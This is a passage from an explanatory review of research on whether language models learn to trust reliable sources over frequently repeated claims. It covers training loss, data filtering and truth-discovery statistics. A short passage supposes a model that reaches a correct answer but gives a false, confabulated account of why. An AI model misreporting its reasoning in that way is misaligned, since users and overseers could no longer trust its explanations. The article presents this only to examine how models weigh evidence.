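# Whether language models can tell authoritative sources from merely frequent ones without explicit training

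## What would it mean for a model to tell authority from frequency?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it. Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, which learn most of what they can state about the world from an enormous collection of web pages, books, articles and forum posts. These documents contradict one another, and only some were written by people who check their facts. For the most part, the model isn't told which ones. Researchers want to know whether it still learns to give more weight to the trustworthy documents or mostly repeats the claims that appear most often.

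### How a model comes to state a fact

In an invented example, forty travel blogs that copy from one another give 1931 as the year the Ellery Bridge opened. The county engineer's register, which almost nobody reads, correctly gives 1934. All forty-one documents are in a model's training data, and a user asks the model when the bridge opened.

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next at each point in a document. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This penalty is zero if that probability was one and very large if it was close to zero. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine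 its output, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty.

Suppose the words "The Ellery Bridge opened in" appear forty-one times, followed by 1931 forty times and 1934 once, with nothing around them to tell the documents apart. If the model gives 1931 probability p and 1934 the rest, the total penalty is −40 log p − log(1 − p). This is smallest when p is 40/41, or about 98%. A model that behaves like this is frequency matching, which means it gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the relevant training text, regardless of which answer is correct.

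Real documents do come with context, though. The blogs have chatty openings and the register has columns of reference numbers, so a good model will predict 1931 in the blogs and 1934 in the register. Getting both right lowers the penalty further, but requires learning which claims appear in which kinds of document. This still doesn't settle the disputed case, which is what the model should output when a user asks for the year with neither blog nor register in the context.

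The surroundings can have this effect because of attention, a mechanism in the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. For each token the network scores the tokens before it for relevance, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and blends in information from those tokens in proportion. A publisher's name at the top of a page can thus affect a prediction a thousand words later. (The vocabulary is unlucky here. The network's weights are stored numbers, attention assigns temporary weights to tokens, and neither amounts to giving a source more weight as evidence. A model may attend heavily to a newspaper's name and still give the answer it would have given anyway.)

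A model that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore add post-training, later phases that teach the model to answer helpfully. They show it good answers, have people or other models rate its attempts, and reward results that pass a check.

A claim in a model's answer can come from the weights, where it was stored during training, or from the prompt, the text the model reads when answering, which often includes documents fetched by a search tool. In the prompt, the source's name usually appears beside the claim. Stored claims have no such label, and the model cannot look up where it encountered them, so it would have to weight their sources during training. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) uses "internalize" to describe the extent to which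 a model treats a document's content as true when answering later questions. A model that had internalized the paper's example sentence, "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", would send a visitor to Rome.

The two routes can also conflict when a document in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, a term that also covers disagreement between two documents in one prompt. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments as showing that models resolve such conflicts inconsistently, and that both the frequency of a claim and cues about its source affect the outcome. Experiments therefore need to establish which influence is stronger and why.

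### Frequency, popularity, authority and reliability

Frequency is the number of times a claim appears in the training data or the prompt. The claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon is false but very frequent, because books and quizzes have repeated it for generations.

Popularity is a property of a source rather than a claim, and means how widely people read or follow that source, regardless of its accuracy. For example, a celebrity site with ten million readers could get a third of its birth dates wrong but state each wrong date only once. Popularity and frequency often rise together because people copy what they read, but an experiment that varies one does not necessarily vary the other.

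Reliability is how often a source's checkable claims turn out to be correct. The county engineer's register is reliable, though almost nobody reads it. Authority is whatever gives a source a claim to be believed, such as expertise, editorial review or official responsibility. It is usually good evidence of reliability, but not proof. In March 2020 the World Health Organization, one of the most authoritative bodies on the subject, told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne, a position it later gave up.

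Readers ultimately want reliable sources, but a document mostly shows signs of authority, such as a government letterhead or a journal's layout. It hardly ever includes a record of the source's past errors. A model could therefore learn to favour official-looking sources without learning which sources tend to be right. The difference would rarely show in ordinary use, because official-looking sources do tend to be right.

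Reliability also varies by subject. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, although people often trust a newspaper over a private individual. A single score per source misses this variation, as *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) stresses in its survey of recent work. It is also not obvious where the score should come from. Researchers who use real news outlets often borrow ratings from an organisation such as Media Bias/Fact Check. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) does this, but acknowledges that the ratings are contested and centred on the English-speaking world, and treats agreement with them only as agreement with one professional standard.

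The problem is harder for a model that learns only from text, because it can't check the text against the world. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore count a source as reliable if its statements are consistent with the rest of the training data. On the bridge alone, the register would fail that test forty to one. But if other documents support the register's other entries, the model could learn that it is generally reliable and give its entry on the bridge more weight. Source-weighting would have to emerge from prediction in roughly this way.

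### Recognising, weighting and reporting

"Can the model tell a good source from a bad one?" runs together three abilities, and a model may have one without the next.

A model may recognise a reliable source without using that knowledge when it answers. For example, it may say that an engineer's register is a better guide to bridges than a travel blog, yet answer that the Ellery Bridge opened in 1931 when the register gives a different date. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Models' ratings of sources correlated moderately (0.41) with established reliability ratings, but how far the models changed their answers after hearing from a source had almost no correlation with its reliability (0.03) or popularity (0.07).

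A model may also give the reliable source more weight but misreport how it reached its answer. Such a model answers 1934 because the register had a stronger effect on it in training than any blog did, but when asked why, it says that most sources agree on 1934. This false explanation of a correct answer is an example of confabulation, a sincere-sounding account that does not describe what produced the answer.

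The abilities don't form a strict hierarchy either. Krasheninnikov and colleagues mark their sources with random six-character strings. A model could come to learn more from documents with one string than from documents with another without being able to describe the difference. So a model's failure to explain a preference, or its fluent explanation of one, is only weak evidence of whether it has that preference.

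### What "without explicit training" rules out

The question is whether a model can come to prefer authoritative sources without a developer telling it which ones to trust, since a preference it was taught would be unsurprising. This excludes labels that mark training documents as reliable or unreliable, instructions to prefer certain kinds of source, and human ratings that reward answers for citing them. Information about who wrote a document is still allowed. For example, a web address at the top of a page identifies the source, but the model still has to learn how reliable that source is.

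Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose raters reward correct answers without thinking about sources. A model could score higher by relying on encyclopaedias, and so learn to weight sources. Nobody explicitly trained that preference, but the model didn't learn it from predicting text, because the raters judged which answers were correct. Developers also choose which documents go into the training data, which changes how often each source appears before training begins.

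With a commercial chatbot, an outsider can seldom tell which of these things happened. Some developers have said outright that they want their models to weigh sources. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models, asks for "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". Askell and Carlsmith, its principal writers, also say that Anthropic might issue further guidelines on how to weigh search results of differing reliability, and that the company may use some guidelines mainly in training, without publishing them widely. So if Claude prefers a medical journal to a forum, the preference may well come partly from instruction.

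Other developers' documents leave similar gaps. OpenAI publishes a long description of how its models should behave, but its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that the description does not cover all of its training or every internal policy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on what they disclose. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for openness about how a company builds its model, including its data, computing power and methods. Only about half of the thirteen disclosed their stages of training and the aim of each stage. One of the 34 points concerns the instructions a company gives to the people who write its training data, where a rule such as "prefer official sources" might appear.

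Asking the chatbot doesn't solve this problem. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows for confidential instructions and tells the model to avoid confirming or denying that they exist. In one example, the model is instructed never to use the word "delve", and when a user asks whether its instructions include that word, the approved reply is a polite refusal. A user who asked about a hidden list of favoured newspapers could expect a similar reply. The model may also have no information about its own post-training.

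For these reasons, the cleanest evidence comes from models whose entire training can be inspected, or from experiments where researchers do the relevant training themselves.

### What a yes would require

To show that it can tell authority from frequency, a model must change its answer when the source's reliability changes but frequency, style and position stay the same. If the register's entry is also longer, better written or nearer the end of the prompt, a preference for it is weak evidence that the model recognizes authority.

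Schuster and colleagues show what such control takes. They invented their facts, so that nothing in the weights could favour either answer, and built 7,440 pairs of descriptions of fictional people, buildings, events and the like. The two descriptions in a pair differ in a single detail, such as a nationality. Both appear as plain tables, which removes differences of style, and the model sees every pair in both orders. The researchers first record the probability that the model gives to answer A when neither table names a source. Then they attach sources, say a government agency to A and a private individual to B, and measure again. In their notation the source preference is

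P(A | with sources) − P(A | without sources).

If A had 50% before and 65% after, the sources moved the model by 15 points, and nothing else in the prompt changed.

The study is careful but leaves two gaps. First, all thirteen models had been through post-training, so the results cannot show where a preference came from. Schuster and colleagues believe that models absorb human credibility preferences from the training data, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Second, an invented newspaper has no history of being right or wrong, so a model that sides with it is responding to authority, or the appearance of authority, rather than to reliability.

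Other designs vary reliability directly, but they have limitations. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) presents a forecast from a source whose record on earlier, independently checked tasks is either 95% or 55% accurate. The source is unnamed, so its prestige can't affect the result. But the prompt states the reliability figure, so the design tests whether a model gives more weight to reliable sources, not whether it can recognize them. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) makes the model infer credibility from the content of simulated websites, their reputations and the links between them. It varies publishing frequency independently of credibility, so trusting whichever site has the most articles doesn't work. It also leaves out sites of middling credibility, because models in pilot runs had trouble telling them from the rest. A good score would therefore show that a model can separate clearly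 good sites from clearly bad ones, which is easier than most of the judgments needed on the real web.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues come closest to the original question. Their source tags are random strings, so they carry no prestige from pretraining. Any systematic difference in how the model treats the tags must therefore come from the researchers' further training, which was ordinary next-token prediction.

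An experimenter can separate authority from reliability most clearly by setting them against each other. Suppose a ministry has been right 55% of the time and an unknown clerk 95% of the time, and the model sees each of their conflicting claims once, with the order swapped across trials. A model that has learned only to favor ministries will choose the ministry's claim.

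## How far does repetition decide what a model believes?

Here, a model's "belief" on a factual question is the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. As the Ellery Bridge example showed, the training penalty alone favours the most common answer when nothing distinguishes the documents. There is also good evidence that repetition matters in real models, but most of it concerns whether a model learns a fact at all, and much less concerns what happens when documents disagree.

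### Why the lowest penalty matches the frequencies

Suppose 100 documents state where a certain person was born. Eighty are forum posts that say Lyon, and twenty are reference works that correctly say Geneva. To begin with, suppose also that the text before the city's name is identical in all of them, so the model has no clue to the source. If it gives Lyon probability p and Geneva the rest, its average penalty per document is

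L(p) = −0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p).

The slope of this curve is −0.8/p + 0.2/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.8. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so this is its lowest point. The same steps give p = q for any other share q, so without a cue, the best a model can do is match the frequencies.

At p = 0.8 the average penalty is about 0.50 nats per document (nats are the units when the logarithm is natural). An even split between the cities would raise it to 0.69. Putting 99% on Lyon would raise it to 0.93, because the penalty on each reference work would be 4.6 nats. A model that favoured the correct answer, with 80% on Geneva, would have the highest penalty of the four, 1.33. Because the penalty depends only on what the documents contain, training would push such a model back towards Lyon.

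The answer also depends on how a program chooses from the model's probabilities. A program that always picks the most likely city will output Lyon every time, while one that picks at random according to the probabilities will output Geneva in about one reply out of five.

If a document's style reveals its source, as it did with the blogs and the register, the model can predict the right city with certainty. Knowing the kind of source then reduces the penalty from 0.50 nats per document to zero.

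Real text offers weaker cues. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) uses a collection of news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% were marked certainly false. If these were spread at random, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was about double that, at 0.09%. An article with one false statement is therefore more likely to contain another. The annotators judged how each article presented an event without checking whether it happened, so this is only indirect evidence about unreliable sources.

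Even a model with zero penalty may give the wrong answer to a bare question. With no surrounding document to go on, its probability for Lyon is

P(Lyon | question) = P(forum | question) × 1 + P(reference work | question) × 0.

If the question gives no hint either way, this is 0.8 again. If the question is phrased like a forum post, the probability of Lyon may rise to 95%, well above its share of the documents. If it reads like an encyclopaedia entry, Geneva may become the more likely answer. The formula has no term for which source is usually right, so a model can learn perfectly what each source says and still repeat the majority's error.

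Frequency matching can also favour the correct answer. Suppose the eighty posts had named ten different wrong cities, eight posts each. Geneva, with twenty documents, would then be the most common answer, and a model that only matched frequencies would seem to favour reference works. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) identifies this as a flaw in earlier experiments, which compared the correct answer with one false answer at a time. In the paper's main experiment, the training data includes each problem twice, once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one. Frequency matching alone would score 50%, so a reliably higher score needs another explanation. When the wrong answers were random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59%, while smaller ones did no better than chance.

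### More documents, better recall

It is hard to count every statement of a fact in trillions of words, so researchers usually count the documents that mention both its subject and its answer. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study, did this for trivia questions. For the question of where Dante was born, it counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around ten documents mentioned both subject and answer, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did. The counts are rough, since only 33% of 300 documents checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

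Rare facts might simply be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues made two further checks. Human annotators, who could read the background text, did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the models' pattern. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on a full web collection and once after deleting all the relevant documents for a sample of questions, about 30% of the collection. Accuracy dropped heavily on questions that had had many relevant documents. It changed little on those that had had few, most of which the first model had also got wrong. This is good evidence that seeing the documents in training causes a model to recall the facts.

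A later study, *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), follows the same relationship through training. It tested 1,197 facts in twelve languages on OLMo-7B, whose developers publish its training data and its checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's document count and the probability of correct recall was already 0.95 after 125 billion tokens, and it was 0.93 after about 1.7 trillion.

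For English facts, the best rule for predicting recall from the document count alone was to predict success for any fact with at least 108 documents. This rule was right 82% of the time, but the model recalled roughly 80% of the English facts, so predicting success for every fact would have done almost as well.

In Catalan, the model correctly recalled 384 facts that fell below the rule's cutoff. Liu and colleagues attribute such cases mainly to transfer from English, where the same facts are common, and find this transfer mostly in facts about named entities. Counting how often a fact appears in one language can therefore miss much of the text the model learned it from.

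Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, measured how quickly the benefit of repetition tails off. They trained eight models, with four designs in two sizes, on the same Wikipedia text and counted the sentences that mention both halves of a fact. The models chose the right answer from a list for 26% to 33% of facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences, and for 79% to 89% of the rest. The researchers then fitted a curve for the probability of a correct answer after x sentences:

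F(x) = 1 − 0.88/(1 + x)^α.

A higher α means a model learns more from each repetition. The best of the eight had an α of 0.12, so on this curve each tenfold increase in repetition removes only about a quarter of the remaining errors. Size helped mainly with rare facts. In the best design, the larger model scored 33% on rare facts, compared with 29% for the smaller one, but on frequent facts the larger model scored 85% and the smaller one 89%.

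### What frequency leaves unexplained

Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, counted more carefully by using software to label some 400 million mentions of people, places and things in Wikipedia. A search for the Buffalo Bills then also finds passages that only say "the team". They trained twelve models of up to a billion parameters on this text and recorded which passages each model saw at each step. They could then compare how often a fact appeared in each stretch of 20,000 steps with whether the model learned or forgot it.

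The largest model recalled frequent facts better, as expected. But it also learned 8% of the facts that appeared only one to ten times, and it forgot 5.2% of those that appeared more than a thousand times. Some of this forgetting may occur simply because the model learned more of the frequent facts and so had more of them to forget. The rare facts it learned are stronger evidence that repetition isn't the only factor.

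Gottesman and colleagues conclude that frequency alone does not determine learning and forgetting. They suggest that it may also matter when in training a fact appears, and whether the text names both the subject and the answer outright or refers to them by pronouns and nicknames. Among facts that appeared more than a thousand times, those the model answered correctly had a larger share of outright mentions. This is a correlation, and the researchers suggest testing whether it is causal by replacing pronouns with names in the training text. Their count of how often the text connected the subject with the answer also predicted accuracy better than the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page did.

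A larger difference from the Lyon example is that all four studies count how often a model has seen the right answer, but not how often it has seen a wrong one. In that example, Geneva's share is 20% whether there are 100 documents or 10,000, so frequency matching predicts the same answer in both cases. The recall studies predict that the larger collection would make Geneva much easier to learn, but they don't predict whether the model would favour it over Lyon. When a model fails on a fact with five mentions, it may never have learned the fact, rather than having learned a more common falsehood. This limitation is especially clear with Wikipedia, because a single encyclopaedia contains few contradictions, which Gottesman and colleagues give as one reason for choosing it.

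One of their experiments does create a disagreement, by giving the model prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is" and checking whether it continues with Rome. The model gave the false answer most readily when the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together in training. At the first checkpoint it gave the false answer 58% to 78% of the time, and it later became much more resistant when the subject and true answer were strongly associated. Repetition thus affects how firmly a model keeps to an answer as well as whether it can produce one. The false statements had no named source, so the experiment can't show whether a trustworthy source would have overcome that resistance.

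### When the more famous answer is a useful guess

Repetition can influence an answer even when no document states the claim. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears about 211 million times in the training text they examined and Brazil 67 million times, although Brazil has about fifteen times the area. Across countries, however, those mentioned more often tend to be larger, with a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithms of mentions and area. A model that knows nothing about areas can therefore do better than chance by choosing the country mentioned more often.

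To find out which strategy a model was using, the researchers predicted its choices from three factors: how often each country had appeared so far, its position in the question, and its true area. They removed each factor in turn and measured how much worse the predictions became. In small models with 163 million parameters, frequency mattered most at first, peaking at around step 200. After that, the models tended to choose whichever country came first or whichever came last. Only models that also trained on enough example comparisons later used the true areas.

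Chan and colleagues tested whether frequency was the cause by training the small models on text selected so that countries appeared about equally often. The frequency phase became much weaker, and the models made correct comparisons sooner. The selection also changed the subject matter of the text, for instance by leaving out much of the material on American politics, so the change in frequency may not explain the whole effect.

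OLMo-2 models, trained at full scale without the added examples, went through the phases in the same order. The researchers tested the largest, 32-billion-parameter model on nine comparisons, each in both directions, such as "larger" and "smaller". At the earliest checkpoint, frequency best predicted its choices in 15 of the 18 cases. These included eight of the nine "smaller" versions, where the more frequent name is usually wrong, so the model was not just showing partial knowledge of the answers. On country area, the 32-billion model began to use the true values after about 400 billion tokens and the 13-billion model after about a trillion, while the two smaller OLMo-2 models never did. Even late in training, the 163-million-parameter models were still more accurate when the correct answer was also the more frequent one.

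This study counts names rather than claims, and none of its questions involves a source. Still, it shows that a model can start by relying on frequency and then move away from it once something else predicts the text better. Cues about sources might displace frequency in the same way if they improve the model's predictions enough.

### Trusted text may also be repeated text

The Lyon example assumed that each document appears once in training, but developers rarely train on the web as they find it. They discard pages they consider poor and often repeat others. Suppose a filter removes half the forum posts and the developer repeats the reference works six times. The training data now contains Lyon 40 times and Geneva 120 times, so pure frequency matching gives Geneva 75%. An observer who knew only about the original 100 documents would wrongly conclude that the model trusted reference works,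 although it had only matched how often each answer appeared.

This is a confound, a second factor that changes along with the one under study. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) document it unusually well in *The Common Pile v0.1*. They assembled a large collection of openly licensed text and trained the seven-billion-parameter Comma models on it. Filtering cut the general web pages from 51.1 million to 6.9 million. They then chose how many times to repeat each part of the collection. The table shows the effect for the version trained on a trillion tokens.

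| Collection | Share of filtered text | Times shown | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers (peS2o) | 9.9% | 6 | 27.4% |
| Stack Exchange forums | 4.9% | 6 | 13.5% |
| General web pages | 3.2% | 6 | 8.7% |
| Wikipedia and its sister sites | 3.1% | 6 | 8.6% |
| US patents | 36.0% | 0.25 | 4.1% |
| Biomedical papers (PubMed) | 8.0% | 1 | 3.7% |
| US Government Publishing Office | 2.0% | 0.25 | 0.2% |

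The mixture gives extra weight to Wikipedia and most research papers, as the confound would suggest. But it also gives extra weight to the Stack Exchange forums, and less to official government publications. Eighty Stack Exchange posts against twenty Wikipedia articles would remain 80 to 20, because both collections appear six times. Against twenty government documents, the posts would make 480 appearances in total and the documents about five, which raises Lyon's share from 80% to 99%. The confound can therefore hide source-weighting as well as create the appearance of it.

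The weights vary like this because the developers set them by judgement rather than by measuring reliability. They first trained a small model on each collection, tested it on standard benchmarks, and found that a collection's size was a poor guide to its quality.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a different approach with a similar limitation. Its developers started with 252.6 billion web documents and used about 3.15 billion in the final mixture, roughly one in eighty. They used a classifier to score pages for quality and repeated the best ones more often. In their illustration, the top 5% appear seven times and the bottom 40% not at all. They trained the classifier to favor text like chatbot conversations and ELI5, a collection of simple explanations from a Reddit forum, over ordinary web text, so a clear explanation of a false claim could score well. Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up only 0.04%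 of the mixture, and the developers did not repeat them.

Removing duplicates complicates the count further. The Olmo 3 developers deleted exact copies and kept only the most recent of each group of near-identical pages. If the forty travel blogs had copied one whole page about the Ellery Bridge, they might be reduced to a single document contradicting the county register. If each had reworded the page, all forty could remain. The developers also note that heavily duplicated pages tend to be slightly better, and accept the loss of that signal. The team behind *K2-V2* (2025), another open model, removed duplicates and then repeated documents according to signs of quality, such as how many years they had stayed on the web. Pages that stay up longer may well be more reliable, but popular myths can persist too.

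Other developers reuse quality ratings from existing collections. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes repeating the highest-rated web text several times and leaving out the medium-rated text. Repeated copies probably have less effect than the same number of independent documents, since the benefit of showing a model the same page again falls quickly after a handful of repeats. Multiplying by the number of copies therefore gives only a rough measure of a claim's influence.

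Avoiding repeats reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For *OPEN-1B* (2026), the developers sampled each collection in proportion to its size and showed the model no document twice. But they started from web collections that other groups had already filtered for quality, and they left in near-duplicates shared between two of them. To tell whether a finished model weighs sources or only matches frequency, a researcher would need to count how often each claim appeared in training, after all filtering and repetition. Open projects such as Olmo 3 publish enough to make that possible, but the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude do not.

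## How could predicting text teach a model which sources to trust?

Prediction should arguably teach a model to prefer the county register to the travel blogs, even though frequency matching gives it no reason to. Sources differ in how often the rest of the training text agrees with them, and names, layout and style usually reveal which source a document comes from. A model that learns more from the sources other documents agree with should therefore predict those other documents better, and training pushes a model towards whatever predicts better.

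The first two steps are hard to dispute, but the third needs some arithmetic. Suppose the training data covers 1,000 bridges. The register and a travel blog each give every bridge's opening year once, and they always disagree. For 900 of the bridges, a third document also mentions the year, perhaps an old letter with no sign of where its writer got the date. The third document agrees with the register nine times in ten and with the blog otherwise.

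A model that has learned from the first two documents must now predict the year in the letter. If it splits its probability evenly, its penalty is 0.69 nats. If it puts 90% on the register's year, its average penalty is

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.33 nats,

less than half as much. The model could eventually memorise the year in each of the 900 letters, but that doesn't help the first time it reads one. A general rule of siding with the register does.

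The other 100 bridges have no letter. The register and the blog each state a year once, so a model that matched frequencies would give the register's year a probability of 50%. A model that had learned the general rule would give it about 90%. It would be weighting sources even though nobody had labelled any document as reliable.

The model can't reread the register when it later encounters a letter, so the register's year must already be stored in its weights, in a form that helps it predict other documents. The blog's year must be stored in a weaker form, or in one that only helps with blogs. For this to happen, ordinary training would have to change how much the model learns from later documents, an effect researchers call implicit meta-learning.

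### Learning what a source says without believing it

The weakest step in this argument is from prediction to belief. As the Lyon example showed, a model can predict every kind of document perfectly and still repeat the majority's error when a question doesn't mention a source.

The letters alone determined the result in the bridge example because they had no visible source. If they had been written in a distinctive style, the model could have learned one set of years for registers, another for blogs and a third for letters. The training penalty would then not determine which set the model used to answer a bare question.

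Prediction can at most teach a model which sources the rest of its training text agrees with, and those sources may still be wrong. If the letter writers had taken their dates from travel blogs, the same arithmetic would have taught the model to favor the blogs. Treating agreement as a sign of reliability requires assuming that the rest of the text is right more often than wrong. That assumption is reasonable for text about capital cities, but poor for text about whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon.

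### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Statisticians showed long before language models existed that unlabelled text can contain enough information to rate its sources. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rate from patient records, even when observers may write down different answers and nobody knows the true one. The method starts with a guess at the true answers, uses it to estimate how often each observer is wrong, uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

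A small case shows why this can work. Take three sources that answer the same yes-or-no questions and make their errors independently. If source 1 is right with probability a₁ and source 2 with probability a₂, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

Now write each source's advantage over guessing as e = 2a − 1, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a source that is never wrong. The formula then simplifies to

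2 × agreement − 1 = e₁e₂.

Suppose sources 1 and 2 agree on 77% of questions, 1 and 3 on 59%, and 2 and 3 on 56%. Then e₁e₂ = 0.54, e₁e₃ = 0.18 and e₂e₃ = 0.12. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives e₁² = 0.81, so e₁ is 0.9 and source 1 is right 95% of the time. The same steps give 80% for source 2 and 60% for source 3, so all three accuracies can be calculated from the rates of agreement without knowing any of the correct answers.

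It did assume that the errors are independent and that the sources are better than guessing. The second assumption is needed because e₁ = −0.9 also satisfies the equations. In that solution the three sources are right 5%, 20% and 40% of the time, and the pattern of agreement is exactly the same. No amount of unlabelled text can rule this out, so any method of this kind, including whatever a language model does, has to favour one solution from the start.

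In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google applied the idea to 2.8 billion statements, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA", that software had extracted from web pages. The basic version of their method starts by assuming that every source is 80% accurate. It calculates how likely each statement is to be true, given which sources make it, then resets each source's accuracy to the average probability of its statements, and repeats both steps. A source's estimated accuracy therefore rises when it agrees with sources that are themselves rated accurate.

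The resulting scores were almost unrelated to PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on links, which Dong and colleagues treat mostly as a measure of popularity. Of fifteen well-known gossip sites, fourteen were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, but all fifteen were in the bottom half for estimated accuracy. The researchers also checked by hand a random sample of 100 sites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5. This is good evidence that agreement between documents can separate reliability from popularity.

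However, the method ranked true statements above false ones much better when Dong and colleagues set the starting accuracies using Freebase, a curated database of facts. Its score on a standard measure of this rose from 0.44 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect. The programs that extract facts can also misread pages. In Dong and colleagues' example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American and two give it as Kenyan, but after five extraction programs of varying quality have read the pages, the count is twelve for each. The final version of the method therefore estimates the programs' errors separately from the sources' errors. A language model that misreads a reliable page could likewise end up underrating it.

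This shows that the information is in the text, but not that next-token prediction extracts it. Dong and colleagues built their program to keep sources, statements and truth separate, and nobody builds that separation into a language model.

### One good source against several poor ones

Once the accuracies are known, probability theory says how much each source should count. Suppose a question has two possible answers that are equally likely beforehand. One source, which is right 95% of the time, gives the first answer. Another k sources, each right 60% of the time, all give the second. If the errors are independent, the odds in favour of the first answer are

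(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.40 / 0.60)^k = 19 × (2/3)^k.

The reliable source alone gives odds of 19 to 1 that its claim is true, and each poor source that disagrees cuts those odds by a third. The odds still slightly favor the reliable source's claim when seven poor sources disagree, but not when eight do.

| Sources giving the second answer | Odds for the first answer | Probability of the first answer | Frequency matching |
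|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 93% | 50% |
| 4 | 3.8 | 79% | 20% |
| 7 | 1.1 | 53% | 13% |
| 8 | 0.74 | 43% | 11% |
| 8 copies of one post | 12.7 | 93% | 11% |

So repetition is sometimes good evidence, and a model shouldn't ignore it. Eight people who looked something up separately can outweigh one expert, but if seven of them just copied the eighth, their posts add no evidence that the first post was right. The eight should then count as one source, which leaves the odds at about 12.7. Frequency matching gives the reliable answer 11% whether the eight posts are independent or copied. If the forty blogs about the Ellery Bridge all copied one original, they should also count as one source.

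The number of possible wrong answers also matters. Dong and colleagues assume that a source that errs is equally likely to give any of n wrong answers, and they usually set n to ten. The odds favoring the reliable source over k poor sources that agree with each other then become 190 × (1/15)^k. These odds are the same as before against one poor source, but two poor sources now narrowly outweigh the reliable one, because two independent sources would rarely pick the same wrong answer out of ten. Mistaking copies for independent sources therefore does much more damage when a question has many possible wrong answers, such as the year of an event, than when it is a yes-or-no question.

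Copying is common. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues mention the premature obituary of Steve Jobs, a false story that spread across many sources. In *Scaling up Copy Detection*, Li, Dong and colleagues describe copying as prevalent among the databases behind websites. They say that accounting for it can greatly improve the search for the truth but can make the calculation 10 to 100 times slower. Dong and colleagues did not solve the problem for billions of web pages.

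A language model would face the same problem with less information, since it can compare two documents directly only if they appear in the same stretch of training text. Removing duplicates before training misses some reworded copies, and it doesn't catch false claims that agree because they follow from the same mistaken rule.

### Newspapers, novels and the majority

*Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether language models develop anything like these weights. It used LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023. The researchers invented 1,000 people and wrote two sets of facts for each, which disagreed on birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. Five biographies in one style stated the first set, and five in another style stated the second. After training the model further on this text, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to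 short statements of each version. Both versions appeared equally often, so a model with no preference would favour each style half the time.

The model favoured the newspaper version over the novel version in 63.9% of cases. It also favoured newspapers over social media (60.7%), scientific reports over novels (61.8%) and correct spelling over poor spelling (59.5%), but it had no clear preference between newspapers and scientific reports. The model still favoured newspapers over novels (64.8%) when the test statements were in the style of a novel, so it wasn't just matching their style. Within one family of models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

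The model may have favored newspapers because they are easier to learn from, rather than because it trusted them. One of the novel-style biographies begins "Once upon a time, specifically on October 22, 1803", which is an awkward way to state a birth date. The model also learned faster from newspaper and scientific styles when there was no conflicting version. Its preference also varied by type of fact. It favored newspapers over novels in 80.1% of cases for birth dates but only 55.0% for employers, and a general judgement about the reliability of newspapers should probably affect both.

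A second experiment answers much of this objection. Li and colleagues suspected that models prefer whichever features mark text that agrees with other text. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers, A and B, and wrote biographies that began with "According to" and a newspaper's name. For some people, they also included biographies that named no newspaper, some supporting A's version and some supporting B's. For the rest, they included only one biography from each group. This setup is almost the same as the bridge example, with the biographies that name no newspaper in place of the letters.

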